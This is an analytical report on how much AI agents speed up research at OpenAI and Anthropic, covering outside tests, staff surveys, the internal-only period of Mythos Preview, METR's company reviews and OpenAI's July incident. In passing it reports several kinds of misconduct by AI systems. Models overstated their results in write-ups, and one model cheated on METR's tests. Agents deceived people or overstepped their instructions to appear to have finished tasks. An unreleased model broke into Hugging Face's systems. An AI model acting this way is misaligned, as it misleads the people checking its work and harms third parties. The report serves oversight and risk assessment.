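An agent that would fail a task on its own can still be useful if a researcher steps in. In the months up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI did not report how long these interventions took, so it is unclear how much time the agents saved. A one-line correction takes almost no time, but an hour spent finding out where the agent went wrong uses up much of the time it was supposed to save.

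OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted a "research intern" by September 2026, and it declared the goal met on the basis of its own measurements. In October, its agents still failed most day-long tasks when working alone. They could nevertheless qualify as interns because OpenAI's definition specifies no success rate and allows for human direction.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by the kind of research work it served. It used a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI R&D into six phases:

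1. deciding what to work on
2. designing research ideas and engineering plans
3. building code and datasets
4. running training and evaluations
5. analysing the results
6. communicating them

In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

This measure understates planning, because a decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. An agent could have a real influence on a company's priorities while producing very little planning text, so OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are more informative. The researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports. They said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed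 came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Tests by outsiders

Three tests from the second half of 2026 examined the parts of research that OpenAI's figures cover least well, such as inventing methods and choosing experiments. Agents did badly on two and beat human experts on the third.

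In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' work as they would grade a submission to a leading AI conference. This design, called a "shadow evaluation", prevents agents from looking up the answers and uses graders who know the questions extremely well. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before.

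Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra chip time for experiments and full internet access. Both of the papers the agents wrote were clear rejections, which the researchers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The engineering went well. The agents repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck in endless technical errors. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

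The agents struggled when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave up on the most ambitious ones within the first ten hours and never started over. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

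This test covered only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. But the scores were low enough that a somewhat kinder reviewer would still have rejected both papers. The failures also recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for the paper.

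In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a published one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in that test, at 15 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 scored 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

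Fable 5's low score may also reflect deliberate limits on the model. Kirgis and colleagues say they did not test it because Anthropic had intentionally limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D. If a developer weakens the public version of a model at this kind of work, outside tests will underestimate the version it uses in-house.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) had the most favourable result for agents. It tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

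Aschenbrenner claimed that automated researchers would use compute at least ten times as efficiently as people. If the *TasteVal* trend continued, models would pass that level on these tasks in about spring 2027, but the gain might not carry over to the much larger experiments that developers run.

The tests' results differ partly because they used different models. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, and on the *TasteVal* trend a model four months older would have done slightly worse than the best expert. The models also faced different human competition. *TasteVal* compared them with experts recruited for the test, while the authors who graded the shadow evaluations had spent months on their questions.

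The biggest difference between the tests is probably how much they left the model to decide. *TasteVal* gave a model a task and measured how efficiently it made progress. In a shadow evaluation, the agent also had to judge what would count as a good answer and when to abandon its whole approach, and it failed mainly at these judgements. A model can be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still not recognise that the project should be dropped.

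Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had agents improve a model's training by trial and error, using a score as a guide. The leading models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined techniques that resembled published ones. Kirgis and colleagues list several other experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks where the goal was to improve a score.

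Agents also seem to be worse at recognising a promising project than at running one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different test despite the similar name, had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. But the test scores models on their agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks.

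OpenAI's best example of delegation fits the same pattern. In July it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, and had saved researchers several weeks. Post-training, which covers the later stages of training, is demanding work, but it follows known methods and developers can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the models' 81-page safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not mention Sol's role. The card does state that none of the models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

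None of the three tests reproduces how OpenAI uses agents. OpenAI's researchers check on their agents' work, and a person who checked the shadow evaluations once a day would probably have told the agents to use better data or start again. Agents that fail badly when left alone may therefore still save a researcher a lot of time. How much the agents' lack of judgement matters depends on how developers make progress. Today's agents can already do much of the work if most progress comes from improving scores on well-defined problems, but people will remain the bottleneck if it depends on open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that accompanies the study, does not settle which is true.

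### Why more activity need not mean faster progress

OpenAI reports that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a great deal over that period, and Epoch AI estimates that it more than quadrupled in 2025 alone. Researchers with that much more compute would run more experiments even without agents. The measure also counts a trivial test the same as one that settles an important question.

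The amount of code written is an even weaker measure. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI led programmers to write more than ten times as many lines of code but had a far smaller effect on how often they released software. Some of the extra code may not be usable as it stands. When METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large software projects, the agents often wrote working code that still needed changes because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the problem is probably smaller now.

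More output also requires more checking. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics is easy to check, since a computer can verify a formal proof, but a mistaken conclusion about a training method can go unnoticed until the company has used a lot of compute on it.

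Amdahl's law also limits what faster coding and more experiments can achieve. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It adds that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

The most persuasive sign of a real gain in the September report, though a small one, is that researchers asked colleagues for less technical help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Researchers were solving problems without waiting for a colleague, which shortens a step that would otherwise delay the rest of the work.

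Some of OpenAI's research effort also went into work that may not speed up AI progress. OpenAI estimates that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of its July security incident.

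### How much faster researchers feel

The November report includes a survey that allows a rough estimate of the progress multiplier. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep access to frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute.

If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents make each person 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as effective. With compute unchanged, equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, the CES formula behind Erdil and Barnett's argument gives a research pace 1.27 times as fast. The answer about compute gives 1.22. With an elasticity of 1, these figures become 1.29 and 1.20, so the estimate does not depend much on the elasticity, which is disputed.

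A multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3 is well below the 1.9 in *AI 2027* for the end of 2026. The survey may understate the multiplier, because people might have imagined going back to last year's agents instead of having none, and managers may value staff for reasons unrelated to the next three months. Still, it is striking that people who use thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day value them at less than half of their team.

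It is also only an opinion, and people have misjudged the effect of AI on their own work before. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

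The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools were from early 2025 and the programmers had only moderate experience with AI. In a later study, METR estimated that programmers from the original trial finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4 per cent faster, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR did not trust these estimates, because some programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. That would leave out the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. To reduce the problem, METR (2026) suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

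Even an accurate measure of speed could overstate the value that AI adds. In a survey of technical workers in May, METR (2026) asked how much more value people created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data, which would have taken much longer by hand but which the project may not have needed. Agents make such work quicker, which encourages people to do more of it, and the extra work adds to the running time and lines of code that OpenAI reports.

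OpenAI could directly test how agents affect its research by withholding them from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and comparing those teams' results with everyone else's. But it would face a more extreme version of METR's difficulty, since OpenAI's researchers say they would rather lose two fifths of their colleagues than give up the agents.

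## Claude Mythos Preview: used inside Anthropic before release

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview to themselves for six weeks before the company announced it, and for 15 weeks before ordinary customers could buy anything as good. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, did most of their work in 2026 with agents that customers could soon buy too. Anthropic published the date of the first wide internal use, so outsiders can work out the gap between internal use and release almost to the day, which is rarely possible.

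### From first use to general sale

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. The company worried that the model might damage internal systems, so it held the 24-hour alignment review before giving staff an early version.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since wide internal use began |
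|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives about 50 organisations access | 42 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, goes on general sale | 51 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, goes on general sale | 105 |
| 12 June | The US government restricts access, and Anthropic suspends the model | 108 |
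| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 127 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come out together | 258 |

Wide internal use began on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement, but the people who trained and reviewed the model must have run it earlier.

If the release gap closes only when the same model goes on general sale, the gap for Mythos Preview did not close, because Anthropic never sold it to the general public. Anthropic released its successor to selected partners as Mythos 5 and to everyone, with extra safeguards, as Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Customers waited 105 days for Mythos-level ability, a little over half as long as OpenBrain's customers wait for the equivalent of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.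 But Anthropic's staff presumably had Fable 5 before its release on 9 June, so the company's lead did not fall to zero that day.

Customers lost access to the model again after the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access for foreign nationals. DW reports that the order also covered foreign nationals employed by Anthropic, so for almost three weeks the government limited internal deployment as well as sales. Anthropic did not have sole control over who used the model during that time, although most discussions of the release gap assume that developers do.

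While they waited, customers had Opus 4.6 and later Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic conceded Opus 4.7 did not match Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also considerably better than Opus 4.6 at AI research. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model, Opus 4.6 averaged a 34-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. An outside tester gave both models an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find those four, but also thought the task was unusually easy to check and therefore well suited to AI.

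### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill in cybersecurity. The model could, without help, find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that exploited them. Opus 4.6 had exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do so very reliably. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours.

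On the day of the announcement, Willison described the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, which could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

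Anthropic chose to restrict the model, since its safety policy did not require it to. A developer that wanted to keep a research advantage would have done much the same, keeping the model from the public while its own staff used it heavily. But the heavy internal use is little evidence of motive. Anthropic feared misuse by outsiders, whereas OpenBrain feared an escape, and a fear of outside misuse is no reason to take the model away from employees.

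The choice of partners fits the cyber explanation better. Google trains some of Claude's main rivals, and Anthropic would probably not have included it among the first to get Mythos Preview if its main aim had been to keep its best model from competitors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the terms of use would have stopped Google from using the model for its own AI research.

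Anthropic later sold a model of this class, Fable 5, with limits that suggest cyber misuse was not its only concern. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 passed some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, along with some attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Kirgis and colleagues add that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's ability at frontier AI R&D. Cyber risk does not explain the limits on distillation and AI R&D. Protecting a research lead would explain both, but a worry about safety could also explain the limit on AI R&D, since Anthropic's own policy treats AI that dramatically speeds up AI research as a possible source of catastrophe.

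Release timing could also help show why a company held a model back. A company waiting for safeguards would release the model once they worked, while one protecting its lead would wait until a rival was about to match it. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards in June, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.6 until July, which favours the safeguards explanation. But this is only one case, and Anthropic may have known roughly what OpenAI was about to do.

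The best evidence is inside Anthropic. Dated records of the decision would show whether its leaders discussed a research lead, and records of chip use would show how much of the model's time went to AI R&D. Anthropic could also have offered the model to vetted AI researchers elsewhere with its hacking abilities blocked. If it turned down a request for such access after the safeguards were ready, that would count against the cyber explanation. Based on public information, cyber risk seems a sufficient reason for what Anthropic did in April, but it isn't a sufficient reason for everything the company did in June.

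### The fourfold survey

In March 2026, when only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, the company polled 130 employees from across its research teams, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It asked them to compare their output using the model with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview.

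The safety report gives a geometric mean of about the same size and notes that the answers varied widely. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so a few very large answers distort it less than they would an ordinary average.

Asking about projects people would have done anyway was sensible, since it was meant to exclude extra work that people do only because agents make it easy. Anthropic still expects the true gain in March to have been somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the wording, and METR had shown that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

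Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the meaning of the 4x figure is unclear. On one natural reading, Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay says a gain that large is very unlikely and gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55x. If the true figure were 4x, its estimate of the time until AI can automate coding would drop from four years to about 1.3.

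Kwa (2026), who works at METR but gives a personal view that some colleagues dispute, starts from output instead of opinion. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code a day as before AI agents. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a simple economic model, the researcher's total output then rises by

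gain = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. The gain stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must be writing it extremely fast to reach 8 times the output in the little time they still spend on it, and the time they save goes into other work. If it is a good substitute, they must be spending nearly all day coding, so each hour of coding has sped up less.

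The estimate is more sensitive to code quality. It falls to around 2 if AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, a figure Kwa derives from METR's 2025 trial and calls sketchy. People may also be writing code that is of little use, or writing it for fun. His central estimate is 2.5, and the guesses for the same staff at about the same time range from 1.55 to 4.

### From busier staff to faster progress

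Anthropic estimates that a fourfold gain in staff productivity makes AI progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need large experiments, and those need chips. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold.

Others think a much smaller gain would do. Redwood Research guesses about fivefold, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying eightfold. Kwa uses a formula that implies about 3.5. If progress rises as a fixed power of the staff's gain, each of these thresholds gives a different multiplier:

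| Gain needed to double progress | Multiplier if the real gain is 1.55 | If it is 2.5 | If it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (Anthropic) | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 8 (AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research reads it) | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.59 |
| 5 (Redwood Research) | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| 3.5 (Kwa) | 1.27 | 1.66 | 2.14 |

The power law is only an illustration, but the spread is a serious problem for Anthropic's policy, which treats AI doubling the pace as a sign of dangerous acceleration. Anthropic's own conversion of its staff's answers puts the company far below that level, while Kwa's puts it slightly above. Anthropic has not published the method behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell whether 40 is reasonable. A survey answer of 40 might well correspond to a much smaller real gain. Redwood Research allows for this reading when it asks the company to say what it means.

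Anthropic gives other reasons to think the multiplier was low. In the first weeks of internal use, employees credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In a separate survey, only 1 of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Respondents complained about its taste, how it checked its own work and how it handled vague week-long tasks.

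The model was a bigger advance than expected from Anthropic's earlier trend, which could mean AI was already speeding up research. Anthropic attributes the advance to human researchers, based on interviews with the people involved. It calls these interviews its most direct evidence but admits they are also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic gained over its rivals in the 15 weeks. The survey compared Mythos Preview with no AI, but rivals could already buy Opus 4.6, for which an earlier Anthropic survey of 16 people had found an average gain of about 2.5. On Anthropic's conversion, the multiplier was 1.30 with Mythos Preview and would have been 1.19 with Opus 4.6. Over 15 weeks, that difference is less than two weeks of progress at the pace of people working without AI. On Kwa's conversion,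 it is about seven weeks. The two surveys had different respondents, and staff probably overestimated both gains, so the real advantage may have been smaller. A two-week advantage would hardly justify withholding a model, but seven weeks would matter more because the leading American companies are at most about two months apart.

### Selling and keeping

Anthropic's accounts show why a developer needs customers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports, from the company's 2 November filing, that quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on short-term compute. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

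A company with such commitments can't easily afford to turn customers away, because its contracted chips cost the same whether or not anyone pays to use them. If keeping its best model to itself had cut Anthropic's third-quarter sales by a tenth, and its costs had not changed, its operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion.

But withholding a model may not reduce sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 compared with the previous quarter. Customers could buy a Mythos-class model for only about three days that quarter, between the launch of Fable 5 and the suspension, and bought weaker models the rest of the time. Axios reports that Opus 4.7 beat OpenAI's and Google's current models on several important tests, so most customers had no better product to switch to. Like OpenBrain, Anthropic could hold back its best model because its second best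 was still competitive.

A company can also choose a middle option between selling a model to everyone and keeping it for itself. Anthropic sells *Claude Mythos 5.2* for $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, but only to vetted security teams and life scientists. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic earns money from both versions and decides what each group of customers may do with the model.

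One reason to keep a model internal is that rivals can't study it, use it in their own research or try to distil it. Safeguards like those in Fable 5 make distillation harder while still letting the company sell the model, but a determined rival can spread its requests over many accounts and make them look ordinary.

A limited release also leaves more compute for researchers, who most want to use a new model just when it tends to attract a lot of demand. Selling to 50 partners takes far less compute than selling to the world. But the developer also gives up revenue, which could leave it with less compute later.

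The balance depends on how much a better agent speeds up research. At the multipliers in the table, 15 weeks of exclusive use bring a lead of a few weeks, which a rival can erase with one good release. If the private model instead gave a multiplier of 4 and the best model on sale gave 2, the same 15 weeks would bring a lead of 30 weeks. Being better at AI research would not by itself double or triple the revenue from selling the model, so the temptation to keep it private would grow as agents improved. Anthropic's willingness to sell in June 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what it, or any other developer, would do with a much stronger research agent.

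### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematical results published in 2026 show that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had better models than it sold. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported.

The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper showing that the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, attributes the argument to an internal model. On the same day, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case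 of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano produced the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4.

The models behind these results were not on sale when the work was done. But the results don't show how far those models were ahead of the ones on sale, in months or in ability. We can't tell from a proof when staff started using the model or when customers will get it. An "internal version" could be a product due out next month or a specialised system that the company never intends to sell.

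The proofs don't show how the internal model compares with a public one, either. A company may give its agents expert guidance and far more compute than a customer would pay for, and some public models might succeed under the same conditions. By July, someone had used Fable, a model that Anthropic sells, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao explained the counterexample, one of the year's most surprising results, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Companies also have every reason to publish their models' successes and not their failures.

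Even a large lead in mathematics might not carry over to AI research, where results are harder to check. The comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on the same unpublished machine learning problem is a better measure of a developer's lead than any of these proofs. To measure the gap properly, a company would have to run its internal and public models on the same research tasks with the same budget, then publish the results and the date its staff first used each model.

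## What outsiders could see in 2026: METR's review and OpenAI's July incident

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation, examine models that only the companies' own staff could use. METR looked at whether agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. It published its findings on 19 May in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

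Two months later, outsiders learned about another unreleased model because of a security breach. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI then found that its own models were responsible.

### Reviewing a company instead of a model

Each company in the pilot gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information, partly through a questionnaire, about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

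Outside testers more often see a model shortly before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks to test one. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June. Sol cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, so its score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

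According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company spent May and June training several models that it never intended to release, and one of them was mainly responsible for the July break-in. A system of pre-release tests would not have covered that model, because no release was planned. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the break-in that release is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests.

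A company review covers the best models a developer has at the time, whatever the developer plans to do with them. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for judging the risks of misalignment than checking a single model at launch. A developer also can't put off a company review by postponing a release.

The timing still matters. METR's window happened to include 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, so a reviewer could have examined that model weeks before the public heard of it. Suppose that each review lasts four weeks and that its dates have nothing to do with those of new models. The chance of catching a model while it is still secret is then

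chance = (weeks of secrecy + 4) / (weeks from the start of one review to the next)

For a model that stays secret for six weeks, as Mythos Preview did, this comes to 19 per cent with a yearly review and 77 per cent with a quarterly one.

### What METR reported about agents at work

METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, as in making code faster or finding security flaws, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one test, MirrorCode, they had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. They also routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it, which adds to the work of checking their output.

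This agrees with the later evidence from OpenAI and the shadow evaluations. It is valuable because it comes from an organisation that had seen both the models and the companies' private information.

METR described internal use as "significant" but gave no figure. In late March, the median researcher at OpenAI was using only about $14 worth of agents a day, and nobody could have worked out from METR's description whether that was typical of the four companies or unusually low. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. The public learned more about the amount of internal use from OpenAI's own reports in the autumn than from METR's review in the spring.

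METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

### If a company had left

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the pilot. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason without an announcement. Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers.

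METR says that wanting to stay on good terms with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it relies on the companies for access to their models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side".

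Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR notified them by sending a draft a week before publication.

The option to leave silently is probably the most serious of these weaknesses. If one of the four companies had used it, readers would have seen a report on three companies with no sign of a fourth. A company may be absent because METR didn't invite it, because it refused, or because it left after seeing something it disliked. For example, xAI has given METR access to models for other work but is not among the four, and outsiders can't infer anything from its absence.

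If people knew that a company had left such a review, they would have reason to suspect an embarrassing finding, but not proof of one. In a hypothetical 100 such reviews, 20 turn up something embarrassing. Half of those 20 companies leave, and so do 8 of the other 80, perhaps because their lawyers object or the work takes too long. Of the 18 that leave, 10 have embarrassing findings, so learning that a company had left would raise the chance of such a finding from 20 to 56 per cent.

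When companies withdraw without public notice, the public sees only the 82 that stayed. Just 12 per cent of those have an embarrassing finding, so the industry looks better than it is. These numbers are invented, but the bias will be in this direction whenever companies with bad results are more likely to leave. METR could remove most of it by naming the participants before the work begins. Some companies would then refuse to take part, so METR may have been right to prefer four willing participants for a first attempt.

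### The next review covered one company

METR had planned regular reviews from the start. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set the goal of assessing whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control. In May 2026, METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot late that year.

No second four-company review appears to have come out by early December. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two exercises, the pilot and one that ran from August to October 2026. The second seems to have covered only Anthropic.

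METR's review did go deeper. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had by 15 October started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish its risk assessments. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which directly addresses the question of faster progress.

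*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding: AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and the use of AI in research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

This speed-up applies to AI progress as a whole, which *AI 2027* splits equally between algorithms and compute. A doubling therefore corresponds to a progress multiplier of 3 on algorithms, which the scenario reaches in January 2027. If AI caused all of the speed-up METR found, Anthropic was about three months ahead of the scenario. If AI caused only half, the multiplier was 2, about what the scenario has for late 2026. At the bottom of METR's range, the multipliers in these two cases are 1.6 and 1.3. The central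 estimate is well above the 1.2 to 1.3 implied by OpenAI's staff survey, but the uncertainty is wide enough to overlap with it.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would help them, and it means the best evidence on this subject may always be the hardest to publish. METR still had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

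The terms differ a good deal between METR reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Best internal models and non-public information | Could redact its own information or leave, but not veto the report |
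| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | One model before release, with its reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the summary |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic | Extensive non-public evidence | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the best evidence |

The review that examined Anthropic's research most closely was the most heavily redacted, while the review with the least access had no redactions. A company has little reason to redact a report by a reviewer who saw nothing sensitive, so an unredacted report doesn't by itself show that the company was open.

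### July and August at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. Because the models were being tested rather than used as research assistants, the incident is weak evidence about how agents behave in ordinary internal work. It is better evidence of how much outsiders can find out about unreleased models, and when.

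| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices early signs of the problem | By 26 August |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent | The same day |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 21 July, in general terms |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in | 21 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down the container service used for training | 18 August, in general terms |
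| After the incident | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | 18 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work with Astra, an unreleased model | 18 August |
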